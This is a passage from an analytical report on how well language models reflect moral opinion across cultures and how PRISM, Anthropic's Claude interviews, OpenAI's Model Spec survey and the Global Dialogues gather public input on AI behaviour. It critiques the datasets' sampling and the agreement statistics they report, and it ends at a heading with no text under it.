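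The models overestimated the moral concern of people in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026). The models tended to exaggerate how much Westerners value care and authority, and to underestimate how much people in most countries value purity and equality. The researchers ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google. They also surveyed 4,666 more people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and questioned the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated the moral concern of non-Western publics. Data from a different questionnaire in 63 countries showed the same pattern. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025)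 likewise found that models failed to reproduce the differences between 19 cultural contexts.

Part of the error may come from how people use rating scales. If Nigerians choose "5" more readily than Canadians, whatever the question, a model that missed this habit would appear to underrate their morality. The human sample came from the internet, so it may also overrepresent educated and well-connected people in poorer countries. Neither point justifies replacing a survey with a model, because the model would have to predict the answers the survey would get. But both make it less certain that the models misunderstand what Nigerians value.

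A researcher who replaced Moroccan respondents with GPT-4o would conclude that Moroccans care less about morality than they say they do, and would have no Moroccan answers to check against. Mohammad Atari, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that models may be more accurate for countries with a freer press, such as Sweden and the Netherlands. If so, they are least accurate where polling is difficult and a substitute would be most tempting. Zewail concludes in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* that social scientists should not replace human participants with models.

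Models can seem to predict opinion well when the prompt supplies most of the information they need. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* covers 125 countries and reports that accuracy depended almost entirely on a single survey figure in the prompt. A model that needs one survey figure to estimate another may help fill gaps in existing data, but it cannot replace the survey that produced the first figure.

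### Local opinion and human rights

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) use an example from the World Values Survey to show that closeness to Western opinion is not always a fault. In the survey, 91 per cent of New Zealanders say it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife. In Tajikistan, 23 per cent do, and most people choose an answer between "never" and "always". GPT-3.5 answered "never", and few people would want its developer to change that answer to match opinion in Tajikistan.

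There is nevertheless a serious case for matching local opinion, as a way of respecting users and not imposing an outlook on them. People in Morocco had little say in the outlook of the chatbots they use. Dolan gives the example of a mental health chatbot that puts personal boundaries above family loyalty when advising someone from an East Asian culture. The advice might sound neutral to the company that built the chatbot, but the user's family would recognise it as foreign. Experiments have also found that models can change users' beliefs, so a skew that most models share could gradually reduce differences between cultures.

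But the user may not share the local majority's opinion, since most of the variation that Wightman and colleagues found was between people in the same country. A woman in Tajikistan who asks a chatbot whether her husband may hit her is not asking what most of her neighbours think. If the model sided with them, it would impose an outlook on her just as a Californian company would, and probably with worse consequences. Adapting the model to each user instead would help her, but it would also lead the model to agree with a husband who believes he may hit his wife.

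Zhou and colleagues tested whether less Western models are more likely to give answers that conflict with human rights. They put World Values Survey questions to five older models, including BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 languages, and Alibaba's Qwen. Three models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) then compared every answer with each article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of these three models marked it as breaching an article.

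The table lists the models from most to least Western. The first column of figures is a rank correlation, which would be 0 if the model were no closer to Western countries than to others. The other columns give the percentage of answers that violated each document.

| Model | Closeness to Western countries | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
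| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to violate human rights, but this is true only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the most Western of the five models, did about as badly as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and worst of all under the declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). GPT-4 may have done best because it was more capable or because its developer trained it more carefully, and five models are too few to tell which.

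The counts are also doubtful. One "violation" was GPT-4's answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections. That is a claim about the facts, and a human rights campaigner might well agree with it. Three of the five models helped to judge their own answers. The researchers classified 150 answers by hand and found that the judges were right 91 per cent of the time, but if about 14 per cent of answers are violations, a judge that never found one would be right about 86 per cent of the time.

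The survey data are stronger evidence against matching local opinion than the models' answers are. Zhou and colleagues found that people in less Western countries were more likely to give the answers the judges had flagged, such as agreeing that a man who cannot father children "is not a real man". A developer that matched majority opinion everywhere would have to build some of these views into its product. Matching Western opinion would not guarantee respect for rights either, since GPT-3.5 agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

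Critics can object that human rights are themselves a Western standard. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule. The regional charters partly answer this objection, because African, Arab and South-East Asian governments later adopted documents that protect many of the same rights. But the African charter gives more weight to collective rights, and the Arab and ASEAN ones give more weight to state sovereignty. Governments also sign declarations that many of their citizens would reject. Still, much of the purpose of a right is to protect people from majorities, so a Tajik woman's claim not to be beaten does not depend on how many Tajiks agree with it.

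The two aims conflict less often than the argument implies. Even with the judges counting violations generously, at least 83 per cent of each model's answers violated nothing in any given one of the four documents. A developer could let a model adapt to local custom on subjects where the aims don't conflict, such as how to address an elder or how much weight to give family duty, and hold it to human rights on the rest. The model could also describe opinion in Tajikistan accurately without endorsing it, as a student or journalist would need. Zhou and colleagues suggest training models on public feedback and written principles that include human rights, though they expect this to resolve the tension only partly.

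Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a rights violation. The two researchers who classified answers by hand agreed on 88 per cent of them, and most of their disagreements were about gender equality and discrimination. For instance, they disagreed on whether refusing to have drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is just a personal preference. The researchers settled the disputed cases after consulting an expert on the Universal Declaration, and the judging models got about 85 per cent of these cases wrong when compared with the researchers' final decisions.

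## What people ask of AI in their own words

A developer who consults the World Values Survey has to guess what the answers imply for a chatbot, but some researchers have asked people directly what they want from AI and let them answer in their own words. Demand for accuracy is widespread, though people who make the same request do not always mean the same thing.

### The PRISM dataset

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through a website that pays people to take part in studies. In late 2023, they asked each participant to fill in a survey and then hold six conversations with language models.

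Survey participants imagined they were instructing an AI model and wrote two to five sentences on how it should always behave and what they did not want to see. They also used sliders to rate how important various qualities were to them, from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89. Reflecting the user's own values averaged only 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides of the middle.

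Participants chose two conversation topics freely, another two that mattered to them, and another two that people in their community would disagree about. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they had rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

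People from different backgrounds often raised the same subjects. For instance, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. But people differed over which replies they liked, even when the question was the same. When shown beside three others, the most popular model in the American sample would be a participant's first choice 45 per cent of the time, which is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance but still less than half.

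Kirk and colleagues also simulated small panels choosing one model for everybody. Panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that the American sample as a whole rated slightly higher than the choices of mixed panels, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white panel. But non-white participants rated those models lower than the mixed panels' choices.

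PRISM's samples from the United States and Britain roughly match the census by age, gender and ethnicity, but its participants overall were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset from several countries, criticises PRISM for lacking diversity of values and leaning heavily towards the West.

### Instructions for an ideal assistant

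Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the instructions PRISM's participants had written, which averaged 40 words. They sorted the requests using ValueCompass, a list of values based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. They adapted the list to fit what people had written, adding codes for behaving like a human and for seeking a relationship with the user. They also redefined "social order" to cover guardrails, meaning the refusals, warnings and content rules that limit what a model will say. They scored a value 1 if the person asked for it, −1 if they asked for the opposite and 0 if their view was mixed or unclear.

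One researcher coded all 1,500 answers, and a second person independently coded a tenth of them. To compare the two, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two people who coded the answers reached an average kappa of 0.49 across the values, which counts as moderate agreement. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two coders agree on 90 per cent of answers about whether the writer wants politeness, but would agree on 80 per cent by chance because few answers mention it, kappa is (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80), or 0.5. A language model that coded the same answers agreed with a human coder about as well (0.55), though it found more values in each answer. The percentages below are therefore approximate, especially for kindness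 and customisation, which the two people interpreted differently.

| Request | Share of respondents (%) |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness (accurate, verifiable facts) | 49 |
| Kindness and support | 23 |
| Usefulness | 22 |
| Politeness | 22 |
| Protection from harm | 21 |
| Answers that are easy to understand | 19 |
| Careful, critical thinking | 18 |
| Customisation to the user or situation | 12 |
| Equality and social justice | 12 |
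| A range of perspectives | 10 |

Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of respondents requested. They most often rejected bias or attempts to influence the user, which 18 per cent opposed and 1 per cent wanted.

Respondents disagreed about whether AI should behave like a human. Of the 229 people who mentioned it, 57 per cent were in favour, 33 per cent were against and the rest were ambivalent. One wanted to feel they were talking to "a real person", while others found the idea creepy or worried that AI would replace human relationships. Some wanted warmth from AI even though they knew it would be fake.

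Of the 162 answers that mentioned guardrails, 65 per cent were in favour and 23 per cent against. Supporters mostly wanted to prevent harm, and opponents complained of censorship. One respondent wrote that a book describing suicide methods in detail had reduced their suicidal thoughts. The same person had been frustrated when a model refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

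These disagreements are real, but only 15 per cent of respondents mentioned human-like behaviour and 11 per cent mentioned guardrails. Those who didn't mention a topic may have had no opinion on it or thought of other things first.

A settings menu could resolve much of the conflict over human-like behaviour. A user who finds a chatty assistant creepy can turn the chattiness off, and is little affected if a stranger leaves it on. Several respondents suggested this by writing that AI should avoid something "unless" the user asks for it. Many critics of guardrails likewise wanted warnings they could override. User-controlled settings might work for swearing or violent fiction, but they would not satisfy a respondent who wrote that AI should not help terrorists, because that person wants the rule to apply to other people.

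Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also compared regions. Latin Americans were about 13 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar people in most other regions to ask for truthfulness. People from German-speaking Europe were over 20 points more likely to ask for careful thinking, and people from Nordic countries were 19 points more likely to ask for customisation. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers had no hypotheses beforehand, tested many combinations and could not explain most of the results. Men were about 12 points less likely than women to ask for kindness and support.

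### The same word for different requests

Most people who asked for truthfulness just wrote that AI should be "factual", "correct" or something similar. Those who explained further differed on how a model should establish the truth. Some wanted it to present every side and let them decide. Others wanted "sourced facts", preferably backed by expert consensus, or peer-reviewed claims. Another group wanted unpopular or politically incorrect knowledge.

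Suppose a user asks whether a vaccine is safe. Someone who trusts expert consensus would want a clear answer with references, while someone who wants every side would also expect to hear from the vaccine's critics. A person who suspects censorship might distrust the answer because health officials agree with it. Something like this happened in PRISM, where a participant who asked about Covid vaccines dismissed accurate replies as propaganda.

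On most subjects, a model can satisfy several of these requests at once, as a good encyclopaedia article does when it cites experts and describes their disagreements. The requests conflict mainly where experts agree and much of the public does not. Most respondents never said what they meant by accuracy, so it is unclear how many are on each side. Many probably had no particular theory of truth in mind and just wanted chatbots to stop making things up.

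Respondents who asked for AI to be unbiased used the word for different principles. Some wanted to remove a white, male, Eurocentric viewpoint and others a "woke/liberal" one, so a model that one group considered neutral might seem biased to the other. This is almost the reverse of Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which citizens accept the same principle for different reasons.

The meaning of a shared word can also differ between countries. For *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) held discussions among members of the public in Nigeria, Japan and Germany in July and August 2024. (The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues are a separate series.) In sessions of three and a half or six hours, participants described a desirable future for generative AI in education, public services or the arts, considered the risks and proposed measures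 to reach that future.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that participants in all three countries valued accessibility but interpreted it differently. When they discussed AI in education, Nigerian participants took it to mean the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation. A company that had only asked people to rate "accessibility" might have sold a personalised tutor in Nigeria, where participants cared more about the quality of the lessons.

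The groups were too small to represent their countries. About 60 people attended the Tokyo workshop (University of Tokyo, 2024), which also covered facial recognition and systems for responding to child abuse, so probably far fewer discussed generative AI in schools. The workshops show that people can agree on a word and mean different things by it, but they don't show how most Nigerians or Germans understand accessibility.

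### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on a far larger set of open answers. During one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked what they would want AI to do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had already taken a step towards that, and how AI's development could go against what they valued. It adapted its follow-up questions to their replies.

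Claude then classified each person's answers under one main hope and any number of concerns. The most common hope was to do better and more meaningful work (19 per cent), followed by personal growth or wellbeing and help with organising life (14 per cent each). The most common concerns were unreliable output (27 per cent), jobs and the economy (22 per cent) and the loss of human autonomy (22 per cent).

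People disagreed about guardrails here too. About 12 per cent of people worried that AI was too restricted, and 11 per cent that it was too agreeable and would go along with users' delusions. A developer could address both complaints with a model that discusses more subjects and contradicts users more often, although some people who want fewer restrictions would probably dislike being contradicted.

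Most interviewees in every region were positive about AI overall, from about 64 per cent in Western Europe to 76 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Their hopes and worries varied more:

- Starting a business was a more common hope in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South and Central Asia than elsewhere. People there often described AI as a way around a lack of funding or staff.
- Help with organising life was especially popular in North America and Oceania.
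- Surveillance and privacy worried 17 per cent of people in Western Europe but only 7 per cent in East Asia, where the loss of thinking skills was a more common concern (18 per cent).
- In sub-Saharan Africa, 18 per cent had no concerns at all, compared with 8 per cent in North America.

People who shared a hope could have different reasons for it. East Asians were the most likely to want financial independence, and they often linked it to family duty. One Korean wanted money to support their parents in retirement. An entrepreneur in Honduras, whom Anthropic quotes under the same heading, imagined relaxing while AI built up wealth.

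All the interviewees were Claude users who had volunteered, so people who had tried AI and disliked it, or could not afford it, were mostly missing. This affects comparisons between regions as well as the totals. Where few people use AI, those who do are probably unusually keen on it, which could explain part of the optimism in poorer countries. About 23,000 interviewees were from North America and only about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa, so the overall percentages reflect North American views much more than African ones.

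Many people began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, they spoke of time with their families. A questionnaire would probably have recorded only the first answer. The follow-up question may itself have prompted the second, since people tend to mention family when asked for the deeper reason behind a practical wish such as answering emails faster. Answers may also have been affected because the interviewer was the product under discussion.

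These interviews provide less direct evidence than PRISM does about which values AI should follow. People described what they hoped to gain from AI and what they feared, but seldom how it should behave. A Ugandan entrepreneur and a Danish manager can want different things from Claude and still agree about whether it may lie to them.

### Choosing between ready-made replies

Most preference datasets record people's choices between replies written by a model, with little or no explanation. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that these choices can misrepresent what people want because the replies are too similar. For example, some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all the replies are secular, someone who wanted a religious one can only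 pick the least disappointing, and the dataset will not show that they wanted something else.

The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, tested this with nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They prepared replies to 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing. For most requests, two replies reflected opposite ends of one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map, a third was balanced, and a fourth was the default answer from Meta's model Llama. Each person chose their favourite reply to 20 of the requests.

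In all five countries, people's choices averaged near the balanced position but varied widely from person to person. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, all the models' answers were almost entirely secular and focused on self-expression, and only 41 per cent of people's scores fell within the models' range. The skew was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

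The comparison probably exaggerates how much more varied people are than models. Each person's score came from about 14 choices, so their scores would have differed somewhat even if they had chosen at random, whereas each model's score averaged its replies to every relevant request. But random variation cannot explain why the models were so far from the balanced position.

When the researchers had a model write four replies to the same request independently, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional reply. Asking the model to write all four together and make them represent diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. Training on PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models, barely shifted a model towards traditional values or any other end of the map. Models retrained on the more varied replies beat the original models in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.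 GPT-4o made the choices and judged the results, so this experiment shows what a model can learn from varied options but not whether users would be happier.

Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the choices were in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how much people disagree about a single reply. In its survey on the Model Spec, OpenAI also asked people to rank ready-made replies.

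### Unprompted answers and ratings

PRISM's participants rated the importance of accuracy and also wrote instructions in their own words, so their answers show how much the way of asking affects the results. Only 49 per cent asked for truthfulness in their instructions, yet the average rating for factual accuracy was close to 90 out of 100. Most of those who left it out evidently still wanted it. They may have taken it for granted, or used their few sentences for something more pressing.

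Surveys about job losses show a similar gap. In Anthropic's interviews, 22 per cent of people raised jobs and the economy unprompted. When Anthropic (2026) gave a representative sample of 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms, 64 per cent said they worried about job losses. The samples also differ, but only about 25 per cent of North American interviewees raised the topic, so nationality does not explain the gap. Open answers are therefore a poor way to count how many people hold a view. They are better at showing which concerns come to mind first, and they can reveal concerns that researchers would not have listed.

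Ratings don't record the conditions people attach to their preferences. One PRISM participant wrote that AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". On a slider for human-like behaviour, that person might have chosen the middle, as someone with no opinion might.

People's choices between replies can also contradict what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the reply with the most errors. The models dated from 2023 and two cases prove little, but they illustrate a problem for developers. Someone who wants the truth but cannot recognise it may choose a reply that is confidently wrong, and a model trained on such choices could become less truthful.

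Community Alignment combines the two methods, since annotators explained their choice in 44 per cent of cases. One annotator preferred a reply about a child's progress because it recognised that children develop "at their own pace". Without that explanation, a developer might have concluded that the annotator liked the reply's length or friendly tone.

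## OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

As in Community Alignment, people in OpenAI's survey compared replies and explained their choices, but OpenAI had a more immediate aim. It wanted to find out where the public disagreed with its Model Spec and to change the text where it could. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that people agreed with the document about 80 per cent of the time.

In 2023, before OpenAI's survey, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in AI, invited 1,002 US adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe turning the most widely supported of the 1,127 statements into a "constitution" and training a model to follow it. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did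 equally well on tests of language and mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which influenced some changes in the February 2025 version.

### How OpenAI compared people with the document

For the August 2025 study, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants could write in their native language but had to be able to read English. This excludes hardly anyone in Britain, but in Japan or Mexico it probably skews the sample towards people with more education and more contact with the English-speaking world.

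Each participant in OpenAI's survey reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. Every prompt came with four responses. OpenAI generated three to represent different realistic opinions about the best answer, and its model GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the four responses and explained their ranking. They also scored a list of criteria for judging the responses and added their own. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

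To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the document to GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, and told it to rank the same responses by the Spec alone. OpenAI calls this set-up the Model Spec Ranker.

The ranker has to interpret the Spec, which is often vague. OpenAI's example is the instruction to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". Suppose a user asks for an essay in favour of abolishing the monarchy, and one response is one-sided while another includes a paragraph of counterarguments. Both arguably fulfil the request, so two careful readers of the Spec could rank them differently.

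GPT-5 Thinking also matched conversations to sections of the Spec by rating how relevant each section was, from 1 to 5. OpenAI calculated the agreement for a section from the conversations that scored 5. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, not overstepping what the user asked for, fairness, and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

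The high agreement on honesty and objectivity fits the PRISM data, in which participants most often asked for truthfulness and most often complained about bias. It is somewhat stronger evidence than PRISM's, because people judged actual replies, so their agreement could not come merely from using the same word. The gap on pseudoscience also fits PRISM, whose participants disagreed about how a model should establish the truth. OpenAI does not say whether participants wanted more or less criticism of pseudoscience.

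### What 80 per cent agreement can mean

OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the company calculated agreement. Its list of limitations refers to "pairwise preferences", which suggests that it counted pairs. Four responses form six pairs, and in each pair the participant and the ranker either prefer the same response or they don't. On one prompt,

agreement = pairs in the same order ÷ 6

Suppose the ranker's order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. The table shows how some possible participants would score.

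| Participant's order | Pairs in the same order | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | 5 | 83 |
| B, A, C, D | 5 | 83 |
| C, A, B, D | 4 | 67 |
| D, C, B, A | 0 | 0 |

An average of 80 per cent would mean agreement on 4.8 of the six pairs. People who ordered the responses at random would agree with the ranker on 50 per cent of pairs. The correction for chance used in Cohen's kappa gives (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.6.

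Counting pairs treats every disagreement as equally important, but a chatbot usually gives only one reply. A participant who swaps the ranker's two best responses would have preferred a different reply, while one who swaps the two worst would not, yet both score 83 per cent. If OpenAI instead counted how often people and the ranker ranked the same response first, random choice would score 25 per cent, and 80 per cent would be much more impressive.

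One obviously bad response could also push the figure up. If everybody, including the ranker, puts D last, they all agree on three of the six pairs. People who ordered the other three responses at random would match the ranker on half of the remaining pairs on average, which brings their agreement to 4.5 out of six, or 75 per cent, even if they shared none of the ranker's views on those three responses. OpenAI tried to make the responses realistic, which should have reduced this problem, but the average does not show by how much.

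On the other hand, 80 per cent may be close to the highest score any set of rules could achieve. If people split 80 to 20 on every pair, a ranker that always sided with the majority would score 80 per cent, and no ranker could score higher. In that case, two participants chosen at random would agree only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The 80 per cent figure would therefore be easier to judge alongside a measure of how often participants agreed with each other. OpenAI also chose prompts on which people were likely to differ, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

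Some of the agreement may come from GPT-5 Thinking rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influences how it interprets the document. A model with that training can agree with people without being given any rules. OpenAI could test how much the Spec contributes by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec, or with another company's rules, and measuring how much the agreement falls.

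The announcement gives no figures by country, and a national breakdown would be unreliable anyway. If a third of the participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each. Even if all 37 had ranked the same prompt, a result near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 16 points in either direction. Each participant saw at most 20 prompts, so the number in each country who ranked any one prompt was probably smaller.

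Huang and colleagues had used a scoring rule meant to stop a majority from outvoting a smaller group. Their software sorted the American participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and then multiplied the two levels of support for each statement:

group-aware consensus = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

A statement with 98 per cent support in one group and 50 per cent in the other scores 0.49. One with 72 per cent support in both scores 0.52, even though its average support is lower (72 per cent against 74, if the groups are the same size). The cut-off for the constitution was about 0.72, which a statement reaches when 85 per cent of each group agree. The cut-off fell there because the researchers took statements from the top of the list until the public's constitution contained as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's, which had 95.

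The same formula would need adjusting for 19 countries, because each additional group lowers the score. A principle with 90 per cent support in every country would score only 0.14. Reporting the lowest national figure, as the max-min rule does, would be simpler, but a country with 37 participants could easily have the lowest figure by chance.

### From disagreements to new wording

OpenAI tried two ways of turning people's disagreements with the ranker into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and suggested changes. The ranker then ranked the responses again using the revised text, and the reasoning model kept the changes that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other version, a researcher read the answers and wrote the proposals, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported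 them.

The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading everything by hand becomes impractical as the number of participants grows. The automated method selects wording that works on one particular ranker, but another model or a person might interpret the same wording differently.

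OpenAI distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where participants wanted something OpenAI already intended but had worded badly in the Spec. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, reproduces one clarification that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", but "general" could have referred to either the subject or the audience. The new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, even if it is about a specific politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

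According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI set aside two other proposals despite considerable public support:

- **Tailored political content.** Many participants wanted the model to write more of it. OpenAI refused because of the risk that someone could use the model to target huge numbers of people individually.
- **Erotica for consenting adults.** A large share of participants supported this, and OpenAI said it fitted the company's own intentions. It postponed the change because it wanted to do more research and product work on safeguards first.

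Under the new wording, a user can get a leaflet supporting a named mayoral candidate. Many participants would also have allowed more targeted material, such as a version written to win over one undecided neighbour, but OpenAI would not. In these three cases, OpenAI changed the text where the public's wishes matched its existing policy, and otherwise kept to its own judgement or timetable.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence for rejecting participants' views on tailored political content. One persuasive letter to a neighbour does little harm, but a model that writes one will write millions. Participants saw only one conversation at a time. Jaques made the same objection to the Moral Machine, pointing out that software applies a rule in every case. But a company can use this argument to reject almost any result it dislikes, unless it goes back to participants, explains the risk and asks again.

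### Who decided

OpenAI's staff made the final decisions on the proposals. The research team revised them during an internal review, which weighed them against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Any employee can comment or propose a change, departments such as research, safety, legal and communications contribute, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. The public can send feedback but does not take part in the approval.

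OpenAI also said that it was less likely to adopt a change the higher up the Spec's hierarchy it went, so public input has the least influence on the strictest rules. The version that followed in October explains the hierarchy (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override root-level rules, such as those against helping to build biological weapons, and only OpenAI can change system-level ones. Developers or users can override most of the rest. Guidelines are the lowest level, and a user can override them with just a hint. For instance, if someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies.

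The public therefore has most say over behaviour that users could often change for themselves. There is some sense in this, because defaults affect everyone who never changes the settings, and few people would want a survey of 1,000 to decide the rules on biological weapons. But users who dislike the fixed rules cannot change them, so people have most reason to want a say in those. OpenAI's interests may also differ from the public's on these rules, since one of the Spec's stated goals is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm.

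Collective Constitutional AI had also limited the public's choices. For example, it removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a model's constitution does not enable the model to report anything. That technical reason was sensible, but the removal also eliminated a question about surveillance on which the two groups of voters might have disagreed.

### What participants did not consider

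OpenAI acknowledges the study's limits. Participants did not read the Model Spec, so OpenAI inferred their agreement with it from their rankings. People can like a reply and still reject the rule behind it. For example, someone might prefer a chatbot's refusal to write a crude joke only because the joke in the other reply was bad, and be counted as supporting a rule against crude jokes that they actually oppose.

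Participants also judged each principle on its own. OpenAI notes that they could support erotica without thinking about children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. Some might have kept that view after considering both. A deliberative poll, in which people discuss a question before answering, is one way to find out, but a ranking task with up to 20 prompts leaves little time for discussion.

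OpenAI did not ask participants whether they agreed with the changes it had drafted from their answers. It concedes that it could only be sure they agreed by going back to ask them and explaining how each change would affect the model's behaviour. This would have been a fairly small addition to the study, because there were only a handful of proposals and OpenAI had already recruited the participants. It would also have helped with OpenAI's own concern that the public may not see a largely automated process as legitimate.

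### After the survey

OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 12 September 2025, about two weeks after publishing the study. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit "public input gathered via a Collective Alignment process" for several improvements. The notes on the next three updates, in October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026, mention no such input. Those updates dealt mainly with mental health, emotional reliance on chatbots and the treatment of teenagers. In March 2026, OpenAI still listed collective alignment among the feedback methods it was investing in, but it does not appear to have published a second round of the survey.

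In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It is unclear whether public input played any part. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* opens with a different reason, that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both.

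Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He regrets that OpenAI removed or played down guidance about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, which it had classed as matters of style. Participants in PRISM asked for kindness and support more often than for anything except truthfulness. The new value of care may cover some of what they wanted, but OpenAI could easily have asked the public about this.

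## The Global Dialogues surveys

The Collective Intelligence Project surveys people around the world about AI every couple of months in its Global Dialogues, whereas OpenAI's survey tested a document that the company had already written. The project had previously worked with Anthropic on Collective Constitutional AI. Each round of the Dialogues has about 1,000 participants from some 60 to 70 countries. The series is one of the few international sources on how people think a chatbot should treat a child or handle a user's money, but its samples from each country are much too small to compare countries.

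### How a round works

The Collective Intelligence Project launched the series publicly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to its *Global Dialogues*, each round includes repeated questions that track changes over time, scenarios about particular decisions, and questions from partners such as AI companies and governments.

Participants come from Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, explains that Prolific gives each region a share of the places equal to its share of the world's population. In regions where Prolific has many members, it also sets quotas by country and sex. Elsewhere, places are first come, first served, so those regions could fill their quotas mostly from one or two countries, and with people who check the website often.

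Sessions last about half an hour and take place in seven languages on Remesh, an online platform for group consultations. Participants answer multiple-choice questions and write answers in their own words, which the software translates for the others. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) explains that they then vote on other people's answers, either by saying whether they agree with one or by choosing between two. Afterwards they see what share of participants agreed with their own answer. Unlike members of a deliberative poll, who discuss the issues in person or by video, participants only read and vote on each other's answers, though the project calls this deliberation.

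### How the software calculates agreement

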